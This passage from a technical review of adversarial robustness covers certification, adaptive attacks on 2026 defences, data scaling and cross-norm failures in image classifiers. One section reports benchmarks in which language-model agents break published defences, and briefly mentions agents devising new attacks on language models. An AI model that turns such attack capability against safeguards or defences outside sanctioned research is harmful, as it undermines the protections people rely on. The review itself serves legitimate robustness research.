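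Making a network's Lipschitz constant L small without losing accuracy is difficult. A network that gives every image the same output has L = 0 but is useless. Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so practical methods rely on estimates or on bounds that may be much too loose.

Khan and colleagues encourage a small L by adding random noise to training images and penalising the network when its output moves too far. Random noise may miss the directions an attacker would choose, so they describe the resulting robustness as empirical, not certified. Their best MNIST model kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.2, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 89.3% at a larger budget of 0.3.

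Randomised smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues, gives a certificate for almost any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the winning label appears with probability $p$ above one half, the certified Euclidean radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

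Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability $p$. For σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, it is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. Raising $p$ to 0.99 gives 2.33 and a radius of 0.58. The formula works because an attack only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift, and the winning label loses its majority exactly when the shift reaches the radius.

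The certificate is harder to use for the maximum norm. Covering every change of up to 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image takes a Euclidean radius of 1.74. Reaching that radius with σ = 0.25 would require that no more than about two in a trillion noisy copies get a different label, which no one can establish by sampling. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on $p$ is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. Noise with σ = 0.5 would make 1.74 reachable, but the classifier would have to give the correct label almost every time despite noise that shifts a typical pixel value by about half its range.

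Certified methods can do better than adversarial training under some threat models. Khan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Voráček and Hein for CIFAR-10. There, the limit on how much an attack can change an image is set in LPIPS, a distance that compares images by a network's internal features instead of pixel by pixel.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy within the LPIPS budget |
|---|---|---|
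| Certified prototype classifier | 80.3% | 40.5% (proved) |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 71.6% | 9.8% (under attack) |

The certified model is ahead even though its figure is a lower bound and the other model's is an upper bound. This is an exception to the claim that robustness needs adversarial training, but it doesn't hold at the usual pixel budgets. At 8/255 in the maximum norm, the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models score about 74% to 75% under AutoAttack.

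A certificate also depends on correct software. Talluri cites a test suite, SoundnessBench, that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

### Proposals from 2026

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* makes one of the strongest claims among recent proposals without adversarial training. Its method, oscillatory predictive learning, uses a network whose internal features are short vectors of fixed length. Over several rounds, each vector turns towards a direction set by its neighbours and the image. A change that affects only a few vectors might therefore fade as the others pull them back.

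The network first learns, without labels, to predict one altered view of an image from another. It then trains on labelled images in the standard way. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack, version for randomised models | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| PGD examples made on a separate ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

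The 76.63% accuracy would beat the two best adversarially trained models the paper lists, at 73.71% and 75.28%, using less than a three-hundredth of the larger known figure for their training compute. But a model's robustness is its accuracy under the most successful attack, and adversarial examples made on an unrelated network already reduce accuracy to 70.59%, below both of those models.

That result is also a warning sign of gradient masking, since white-box PGD should fool the model more often than examples made on another network. The paper acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks might lower the score further.

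Some of the other checks look reassuring. Accuracy falls steadily as PGD takes more steps, and Square Attack does worse than the gradient-based attacks. But Popovic and colleagues warned that such checks can miss masking in randomised defences like this one.

All the attacks were general-purpose. The gradient attacks averaged over the network's random starting state, which is a basic adaptation, but none addressed the repeated turning of the vectors. The randomised version of AutoAttack contains only two attacks, both forms of Auto-PGD, and leaves out the targeted attack and FAB, which were among those that exposed weaknesses in the networks trained on robust datasets. The researchers also trained a variant without randomness, which scored 76.81%, so anyone could run the full AutoAttack on it.

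The comparison with DiffPure has a similar problem. The paper uses the original accuracy figure for DiffPure, 71.29%, although it cites Lee and Kim, who had shown that AutoAttack overstates the robustness of such defences.

The robustness is also unusually sensitive to the settings. Increasing the vector size from two numbers to four cuts the network's accuracy under attack from 76.63% to 0.03%, although its clean accuracy rises to 92.06%. The researchers suggest that two-number vectors are too constrained to follow an attack, but gradient attacks may simply fail on the smaller vectors and work on the larger ones. Two training runs with identical listed settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%, which could be a listing error or a sign that the effect is unstable. An attack designed for this network would help to settle these questions.

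Other 2026 papers did run adaptive attacks on their own defences. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) protects CLIP, the image model trained on captions, with a detector whose response is meant to reveal attacked images. The adaptive attack raises the classification loss while keeping this response $p(x)$ below the detection threshold τ:

$$\max_{x}\; L(x, y) - \beta\,\max\big(0,\; p(x) - \tau\big)$$

With β = 0, the attack ignores the detector and defended CLIP keeps 39.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy falls to 27.2% at β = 0.1 but rises to 34.7% at β = 1, because the attack then puts so much weight on avoiding detection that it fools the classifier less often. The defence still helps, since undefended CLIP keeps only 0.3% at β = 0.1. However, a β between the tested values or a different form of attack could lower accuracy further.

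*Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) also defends CLIP-type models at test time. The paper tests its defence with an adaptive attack that averages over random transformations and uses approximate gradients, and about 81% of the resulting images still exceeded the detection threshold. These tests are more informative than PGD alone, but the people who ran them also designed the defence, as was true of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

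Simple image cleaning remains a weak defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read screenshots of web shops. An adaptive attack reduced accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% when the defence was JPEG compression, and from 39.6% to 12.1% when it was added noise. The test used only 60 pages, so the figures are uncertain, but the drops are far larger than the uncertainty. Athalye and colleagues had defeated JPEG compression in much the same way eight years earlier.

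### How well AI agents break defences

Attacking a new defence takes expert time, which is one reason weak defences can go unchallenged. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can carry out these attacks. It includes 51 working implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images that stay within the usual limit on changes. The attack succeeds if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

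A perfect attacker might not reach 100% on this measure, because some defences are robust. Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, would narrowly count as unbroken, with 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy of 87.3%.

The researchers' agent works through four stages. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the number of real implementations that passed each stage was:

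1. Run the defended model on an image: 31 of 51.
2. Make it possible to compute gradients: 22.
3. Carry out a successful one-step attack: 13.
4. Extend it to a successful multi-step attack: 11.

Most failures came from handling the code, before the models got as far as attack strategy. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, largely because the models kept calling functions that version lacks. When the code ran but the gradients were misleading, the agent never found the right fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified course versions but only 13% of the real ones, at about 50 cents per defence.

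In the conference version a few months later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences by itself. Several agents combined broke 37% of these and 87% of the simplified ones. These figures are from mid-2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then, so current models could probably break more.

In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new attacks on language models, and these outperformed more than 30 earlier methods.

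## What is gained by combining better data with adversarial training?

At the usual pixel budgets, no modified dataset or other kind of model has yet replaced adversarial training. A network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 alone withstands PGD on nearly all of its 50,000 training images but on only about 47% of the test images. This gap suggests that the network has too few examples to learn from, so researchers have added more training images. The most robust networks now keep about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

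### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, worked out how many examples a classifier needs for clean accuracy and how many for robust accuracy. They used artificial data in which each example $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers with a label $y$ of +1 or −1:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z$$

The list $\theta^*$ is the same for every example, and the learner does not know it. Its Euclidean length is $\sqrt d$, so a typical entry has a size of about 1. The noise $z$ comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, and σ sets its strength. A simple way to estimate $\theta^*$ is to multiply each of $n$ examples by its label and take the average:

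$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

The classifier then predicts the sign of $w^\top x$.

When σ is a small enough multiple of $d^{1/4}$, a single example gives 99% clean accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy in the maximum norm with budgets up to 0.25, the averaging method needs at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, although one is again enough when the budget is very small. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can manage with many fewer. With fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, robust accuracy is at most about 50%, which a classifier could reach by always giving the same label.

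Suppose that $d$ is one million, $\sigma$ is 15.8, every entry of $\theta^*$ is 1 or −1, and the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ is 0.25. Each weight in $w$ is the correct value plus an error with a standard deviation of $15.8/\sqrt n$. On average, the correct part of each weight adds 1 to the margin. On a clean test example, the errors multiply unrelated noise, so their effects mostly cancel. But an attacker can subtract $\varepsilon$ times the absolute value of every weight from the margin, as in the earlier formula for linear classifiers, and that absolute value includes the error.

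| Examples | Average size of a weight | Margin per number before the attack | Margin per number removed by the attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | 1 | 3.16 | over 99.99% | 0% |
| 10 | 4.07 | 1 | 1.02 | nearly 100% | 42% |
| 20 | 2.93 | 1 | 0.73 | nearly 100% | over 99.99% |

One training example is enough for clean accuracy but not for accuracy under attack, because the attacker exploits many small errors at once. If $d$ grows a hundredfold and σ grows as $d^{1/4}$, one example is still enough for clean accuracy, but robust accuracy requires about ten times as many examples as before.

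The lower limit on training data applies to every algorithm, including adversarial training, so every method fails until it has enough data. The implicit bias of gradient descent is a separate obstacle, which makes standard training fail even with unlimited data in Allen-Zhu and Li's sparse-pattern model. Both obstacles could exist for photographs, in which case neither more data nor adversarial training would be enough alone.

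The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second dataset, every number is 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each number to 1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST is close to this case, since most of its pixels are almost black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a rounding step to an MNIST network, it needed far fewer examples to become robust. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did.

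Model size may matter as well as data. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) derive the two sample sizes again and connect them with work suggesting that robust models also need many parameters.

### Unlabelled photographs

Collecting labelled images is expensive. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the extra images do not need labels from people. Robustness mostly requires that the prediction stay the same in the neighbourhood of an image, and a network can learn that without knowing the right answer. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

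1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Let it label the extra images.
3. Train a new network on both sets with TRADES.

The first classifier does not have to be robust, because it only labels images that nobody has attacked.

The artificial data show why some wrong labels do little harm. If two thirds of the guessed labels are right, the correct ones contribute $\theta^*$ to the average and the wrong ones contribute $-\theta^*$, so the average is roughly $\theta^*/3$ plus noise. Dividing $\theta^*$ by three doesn't change the sign of the score, and the noise shrinks as the number of examples grows. Carmon and colleagues proved that this takes only a constant factor more unlabelled examples than labelled ones.

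For CIFAR-10, they took extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which other researchers had picked the CIFAR-10 images by hand. They used a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these" to select 50,000 more images per class, and removed any that were close to a test image. With these 500,000 extra images, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% against 84.9%. The same network scored 59.53% under AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's re-test.

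The gain also appears in certified accuracy, which is not measured with attacks, so weak attacks cannot explain it. Carmon and colleagues trained a second pair of networks with random noise instead of attacks and certified them by randomised smoothing. For perturbations of up to 2/255, the extra images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%.

An experiment on SVHN tested how much the labels on extra data contribute. The dataset has 73,000 main training images and 531,000 easier extra ones, all labelled. Adversarial training on the main set gave 75.3% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. Adding the extra images without their labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding them with their labels raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from the images. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on 8,000 labelled images plus the 500,000 unlabelled ones beat the networks trained on all 50,000 labelled images.

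The extra images must be new, but some can be irrelevant. Altering the existing images with two strong forms of data augmentation raised clean accuracy but barely improved robust accuracy. Robustness still improved noticeably when random pictures from the larger collection made up half of the extra data. Adding more images has diminishing returns, since 100,000 extra images gave about half the benefit of 500,000.

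### Generated images

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew the collection because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, tried to do without it. They used a diffusion model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to generate up to 100 million new ones, then labelled these with an ordinary classifier that was 95.68% accurate. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model that generates images of a requested class, so they needed no separate classifier to label them.

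The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for two sizes of network, WideResNet-28-10 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16. (Gowal and colleagues added a further attack and report the lower score.)

| Images added to the 50,000 originals | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.44% | 57.14% |
| Photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images | 59.53% | 65.87% |
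| 1 million generated (Gowal and colleagues) | 60.73% | 63.58% |
| 100 million generated (Gowal and colleagues) | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 1 million generated (Wang and colleagues) | 63.35% | 65.54% |
| 50 million generated (Wang and colleagues) | 67.17% | 70.69% |

A million generated images add about six points to either network, and 50 million from the newer model add about 13. Not all of this gain is due to the data, because the runs with 50 or 100 million images also trained for four or five times as many epochs as those with one million. But longer training without extra images tends to cause robust overfitting, and Wang and colleagues found that their generated images removed it, so more data seems to make long training worthwhile.

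Clean accuracy also rose. For the larger network, it went from 85.29% without extra images to 88.74% with Gowal and colleagues' 100 million images and 93.25% with Wang and colleagues' 50 million. Standard training gives about 95% or 96%, so enough data and a large enough network can recover most of the clean accuracy that adversarial training usually loses on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues' artificial dataset, where the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable, is a poor guide to the size of that conflict on CIFAR-10.

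A generator trained only on the original training set can still help, because it fills in the space between the training images with plausible variations, and adversarial training needs many images to cover that space. Gowal and colleagues checked that the generator was not just copying. They took 10,000 generated images and used the features of a standard network to find the closest match to each one among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. About 29% were closest to a training image and 29% to a test image, so the generated images were no nearer to the training images than to images the generator had never seen. With mixup, which blends pairs of training images, 90% were closest to a training image, which may be why mixup does little for robustness.

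The choice of generator made a large difference. With a million images each, four generative models raised the smaller network from 54.44% to between 55.51% and 60.73%, and the diffusion model was the best. Gowal and colleagues also tried a crude method, drawing blurry, unrealistic images from a normal distribution fitted to the pixels of each class. Mixing these with real images in the best proportion gave 55.37%, a gain of 0.93 points, compared with a standard deviation of 0.39 between training runs.

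Researchers usually measure the quality of generated images by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares their statistics with those of real images and is lower for better images. FID only roughly predicts how useful images will be for improving robustness. Images from StyleGAN2 had a lower FID than those from the 2021 diffusion model (2.57 against 3.15), but training with the StyleGAN2 images produced a network that was 2.6 points less robust.

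Still, the newer diffusion model has both a lower FID and better results. With a million images from the newer model, the small network became as robust as it did with 100 million from the older one, and it took a fifth of the epochs. Wang and colleagues also discarded the four fifths of the newer model's images that a classifier rated lowest, which may account for some of the improvement. They trained this network five times, and its robust accuracy varied by only about 0.12 points.

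The evidence is thinner outside CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at 4/255, Gowal and colleagues found that generated images raised robust accuracy only from 44.44% to 45.30% and left clean accuracy unchanged. On Tiny ImageNet at 8/255, a generator trained on that dataset alone raised the robust accuracy of Wang and colleagues' network from 21.56% to 23.40%. A generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%, but that generator was trained on many more real photographs, since Tiny ImageNet is a small part of ImageNet. For harder datasets, collecting more photographs may therefore help more than finding better ways to generate images from existing ones.

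### Data and training side by side

All of these runs used adversarial training. To measure the effect of the extra images without it, Carmon and colleagues also trained a network on the same 550,000 images in the standard way. Together with the TRADES results, this nearly completes a two-by-two comparison. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

| CIFAR-10 training images | Standard training | Adversarial training (TRADES) |
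|---|---|---|
| 50,000 originals | 96.0%, about 0% | 84.9%, 55.4% |
| Originals plus 500,000 photographs | 96.4%, 0% | 89.7%, 62.5% |

With eleven times as much data, standard training gains 0.4 points of clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is still 0%. Adversarial training gains about five points of clean accuracy and seven of robust accuracy from the same data. Extra images improve robustness only when they are used to train for it, so the benefits of more data and adversarial training are not simply additive. The 0% result is reliable even though it was measured with PGD, because a stronger attack could not raise it.

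Only the top-left cell lacks a matching robustness test, so its 0% comes from other networks. Li, Wang and colleagues, for example, measured 0.00% under AutoAttack at only 4/255, half the budget here, so the true value is hardly in doubt. The adversarial run on the original images used a slightly deeper network, but Carmon and colleagues attribute the seven-point gain directly to the added data.

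A harder test of standard training would use tens of millions of generated images instead of 500,000 photographs. Gowal and colleagues' and Wang and colleagues' main comparisons all use adversarial training, so they don't show how standard training would do with that many images. A large effect would be surprising, because Zimmerli and colleagues found that errors fell only slowly as ordinary training data increased, even against attacks far weaker than PGD.

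### A scaling law for robust accuracy

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) carried out 238 adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10 to find out how best to divide a fixed budget among more images, better images and larger networks. The networks had from 6 million to 316 million parameters, and most training sets had from 5 million to 100 million generated images. The researchers varied image quality by using three kinds of generator and by running one of them for fewer denoising steps, which gave seven levels of FID from 1.65 to 35.54. Nearly all runs used each image only once.

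They measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Adversarial training is expensive by this measure. A standard training step costs about as much as three passes of an image through the network, one forward and a backward pass that costs twice as much. A step of TRADES with a ten-step attack costs about 27:

- 1 pass to get the output for the clean image
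- 20 for the attack, since each step needs a forward pass and a cheaper backward pass that computes only the pixel gradient
- 2 to compute the loss on the clean and attacked images
- 4 to compute the gradient for the weights from both images

Each step is therefore nine times as expensive as in standard training.

The researchers then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on test images. This loss adds the ordinary loss on clean images to five times the penalty for changes in the output under attack. With $N$ parameters and $D$ training images, it is

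$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third depends on neither, so it sets a floor on the loss that only better images can lower. Poor images raise this floor and leave less for extra data to improve, which is why the FID has a negative power in the second term. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula to images from four generator settings, and it also predicted the losses for two settings they had left out. It was less accurate for the very worst images, for which they fitted a more complicated version.

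A separate fit converts the loss into robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which usually comes out about one point above AutoAttack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.26 - 0.75\,L$$

The table below applies the two formulas, using unrounded coefficients in the second. The first row uses the size of the largest network the researchers trained, and the next two multiply both its parameters and its images by ten.

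| Parameters | Images | FID | Training compute (FLOPs) | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 366 million | 500 million | 1.65 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.70 | 74% |
| 3.66 billion | 5 billion | 1.65 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 0.64 | 78% |
| 36.6 billion | 50 billion | 1.65 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.61 | 80% |
| No limit | No limit | 1.65 | No limit | 0.56 | 84% |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | No limit | 0.48 | 90% |

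Ten thousand times as much compute would add only about six percentage points of robust accuracy. Even with infinite compute, robust accuracy would level off at 84% using the best images that Bartoldson and colleagues could generate, and at 90% using images statistically identical to CIFAR-10.

### Cheaper training and a new record

The formula also shows how to use compute more efficiently. With good images, the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.48, and the best number of images grows as compute to the power 0.52. With 100 times as much compute, it is therefore best to use about nine times as many parameters and eleven times as many images. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' record network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on.

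Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, using the same training compute but more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network, and needs less than a third of the compute to run. They could also match the old record with 20% less training compute. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss.

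Their best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, drawn from 300 million different ones. One in eight of the training images was a real CIFAR-10 image. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images, close to the formula's prediction. Another network, trained on 300 million generated images and no real ones, scored 71.7%, so the original photographs are not essential once a generator has been trained on them.

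Scores have risen little since then. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, the 2026 paper on oscillatory networks, lists one adversarially trained model with a higher score, 75.28%. If that list is complete, the record rose by about 1.6 points in two years, compared with about 14 points between Croce and Hein's 2020 re-test and 2024. This would fit the slow growth the scaling law predicts.

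### Images that no longer match their labels

A ceiling of 90% could be due to a weakness in the training method, or to some attacked images having no right answer. An attack with a budget of 8/255 is meant to leave the object recognisable, but it can make a horse in a blurry 32 × 32 image look like a dog.

To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later classified the clean versions too. The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, so the attack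 had produced a convincing picture of the wrong class. The rest were too unclear to recognise.

The people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images that the network got wrong. If they would also have been right about the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Removing the invalid images raises their accuracy to 96.46% and the network's from 73.71% to 79.49%. By this estimate, invalid images account for about six points of the network's apparent error, and the network is still about 17 points less accurate than people.

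The comparison favours people in one way, because the attack targeted the network and nobody searched for changes that would fool a human. GPT-4 had the same advantage when it correctly classified 44% of the images that had fooled the network. This result does not show that GPT-4 is more robust, because an attack on GPT-4 would have produced different images.

It is also doubtful that attacks alone explain the 10% of human errors. The same people got fewer than 90% of these images right even without an attack, so some were already hard to classify. The estimate is rough because there were only three participants, all from the research team.

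The close match between the 90% human score and the scaling law's 90% ceiling may be partly a coincidence. The law extrapolates from networks that score at most about 74%, and small changes in the fit move the ceiling. The more complicated version of the formula has a lowest possible loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 87%. Whatever the exact ceiling is, 100% is unattainable on this test because some of the images are invalid.

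Reaching the human score by scale alone looks impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with an unlimited supply of real CIFAR-10 images. That is about 700 million times the compute of their best network, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The estimate assumes the same training method and type of network, and they conclude that further progress depends on improving both. A better method could change the constants in the formula, including the floor.

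Bartoldson and colleagues also found that even the weaker attacks used during training can create invalid images. In one example, ten steps of PGD turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, which the network then had to learn to classify as a horse. Filtering out such images, or attacking them less strongly, might improve the training data, but they leave this for future work.

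### Two kinds of joint defence

All the gains so far come from adding natural-looking images. These images presumably contain the same fragile patterns as ordinary photographs, and adversarial training teaches the network not to rely on those patterns. Li, Wang and colleagues called for training against weaknesses in both the data and the model just after testing datasets meant to lack most of the useful but fragile patterns. Their suggestion could therefore also mean adversarial training on such a dataset, but neither they nor the other researchers discussed here tested that combination.

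The artificial datasets give little reason to expect a large benefit from combining the two. In the dataset with one strong feature and 900 weak ones, adversarial training already drops the weak features, so deleting them first would not change the final classifier. In Schmidt and colleagues' data, typical entries are about equally robust and equally useful, so there is nothing to remove, and only more examples help. Removing fragile patterns from the data might still help a network with few training images, because the network would have fewer of them to rule out.

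Altering the training images could also do harm by removing useful information that is entangled with the fragile patterns. The altered images differ from the test images, and this difference seemed to lower robust accuracy by about 14 points in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment.

A simple, direct test would be to train the same network adversarially on the original images, on the stripped images, and on both together, then attack the three resulting networks with AutoAttack at 8/255. The adversarially trained network used to make the stripped images should be trained only on the original 50,000 images, because otherwise the stripped images could pass on what it had learned from extra data. Adding a million generated images would be a natural comparison, since this raises the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 by about six points.

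## Where do adversarially trained models still fail?

The best CIFAR-10 networks still misclassify about a quarter of the test images under AutoAttack at 8/255, even after training on hundreds of millions of generated images. This result covers only the norm and perturbation budget used in training. Stronger attacks within the same limit reduce accuracy only slightly further, but other kinds of change to the image often reduce it far more.

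### Attacks stronger than AutoAttack

Several groups have looked for adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, examine the margin loss $z_{\max} - z_y$, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. An attack can increase this loss by raising the wrong logit or lowering the correct one, but the two may require opposite changes to the same pixel. The attack then follows the term with the larger gradient, even if only the other direction leads to an error.

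Their example is a classifier that takes a single number as input. The input starts at 0, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −2 and 2. The correct class's logit falls steeply to the right, so the attack moves to 2, where the prediction is still correct. The wrong class's logit rises more gently to the left, and at −2 it would have overtaken the correct class's logit. The margin decomposition attack therefore spends its first 20 steps on only one of the two logits, switching to the other at each restart, and the remaining 80 steps on the full loss, which combines both.

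Label smoothing is one cause of this imbalance. It trains a network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes, which tends to flatten the slopes of those classes' logits. When Ma and colleagues added it to standard PGD training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under their own attack fell from 44.70% to 44.54%. PGD can therefore overstate the robustness of adversarially trained networks too.

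AutoAttack already catches most of these cases. Ma and colleagues replaced two of its four attacks with versions of their own attack and tested 17 adversarially trained networks. Robust accuracy fell at most 0.40 points below the standard AutoAttack result, and usually by 0.05 or less. Talluri reports that the same type of attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models, but the number of wins makes it sound more damaging than it is.

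In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used the same two stages but compared probabilities instead of logits. They combined their attack with targeted Auto-PGD and ran it on 29 leading RobustBench models. The models scored 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than under AutoAttack, and the evaluation took a quarter of the time. They also ran 17 attacks in sequence on the top ten CIFAR-10 models. Nine models lost 0.07 to 0.18 points, and one lost 0.99.

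The table compares these drops with the collapse of a network with standard training on a robust dataset. All attacks are on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the number of PGD steps varies.

| Network | PGD | AutoAttack | Later attack ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN, standard training on the adv-KIP dataset | 67.03% | 0.00% | – |
| Standard PGD training | 45.32% | 44.45% | 44.45% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 52.54% | 52.51% |
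| Feature scattering, with label smoothing | 69.35% | 36.65% | 36.25% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 50 million generated images | 73.60% | 70.70% | 70.56% |
| "Mixing", the model that lost 0.99 points | 74.96% | 68.06% | 67.07% |

Feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training, loses almost half its apparent robustness when it is tested with AutoAttack instead of PGD. The other adversarially trained networks lose between one and seven points. None of the five loses more than one further point after AutoAttack, by which stage the data-only defence has no robustness left.

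The newest of these attacks, from *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), search for the smallest change that fools the network, as FAB does. If the smallest change found for an image has size 0.03, the image counts as robust at every budget below 0.03, so one run gives the accuracy at all budgets. The researchers combined several such attacks, kept the smallest change that any of them found, and set each attack's number of steps based on its performance on 17 other models.

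On 13 models that were not used to make this choice, the ensemble was slightly weaker than AutoAttack in the maximum norm, with models scoring 0.2 points higher against it on average. In the Euclidean norm it was stronger, with scores 1.5 points lower on average and a largest drop from 20.3% to 15.5%. But for all four CIFAR-10 networks in the study that had trained in the Euclidean norm, the score changed by at most 0.1 points, or one image in the 1,000-image test. AutoAttack therefore seems close to the limit of known attacks when a network faces the norm it trained for, and somewhat weaker when it faces a different one.

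Scionis and colleagues use only gradient-based attacks in their ensembles and measure success only against the best of the attacks they tried, so an undiscovered kind of attack could do better.

### Training for one norm, testing in another

Scionis and colleagues also tested each network in norms it had not trained for, including the $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, their $\ell_1$ budget of 12 lets an attacker turn one value from black to white, about 32 times the change that a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 allows. However, the attacker cannot change all 3,072 values by 8/255, because those changes add up to about 96.

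The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Trained against | $\ell_1$, 12 | Euclidean, 0.5 | Maximum norm, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm (Gowal and colleagues) | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| Maximum norm (Engstrom and colleagues) | 4.7% | 59.3% | 51.0% |
| Euclidean norm (Engstrom and colleagues) | 26.2% | 70.3% | 29.6% |
| $\ell_1$ norm | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| All three norms | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
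| Changes to a limited number of pixels | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

Training against maximum-norm attacks protects well against Euclidean attacks of the usual size, but hardly at all against $\ell_1$ attacks. Gowal and colleagues' network has one of the highest maximum-norm scores in the study, yet it does worse than random guessing at the $\ell_1$ budget. Training against changes to a few pixels gives almost no protection against attacks in the other three norms.

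The ten ImageNet networks in the study were all trained against maximum-norm perturbations. Their accuracy ranges from 27.7% to 53.9% under maximum-norm attacks of size 4/255, but from 1.4% to 34.3% under Euclidean attacks of size 3. Two networks with similar accuracy under maximum-norm attacks can differ greatly in accuracy under attacks in another norm.

The ranking of networks also depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the Euclidean budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places. Some of this movement is expected, because training at a given budget teaches a network little about perturbations larger than that.

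### Why several norms at once cost accuracy

The network that trained on all three norms has balanced scores, but it falls 11 to 31 points short of the best score in each column. Different groups made these networks, so the training attacks are not the only difference. In fact, the network that trained only on $\ell_1$ attacks does at least as well in every column. But there is also a reason to expect a conflict between norms, which the linear classifier shows. An attack with budget ε lowers its margin by

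$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| \;\text{ in the maximum norm}, \qquad \varepsilon\max_i |w_i| \;\text{ in the } \ell_1 \text{ norm.}$$

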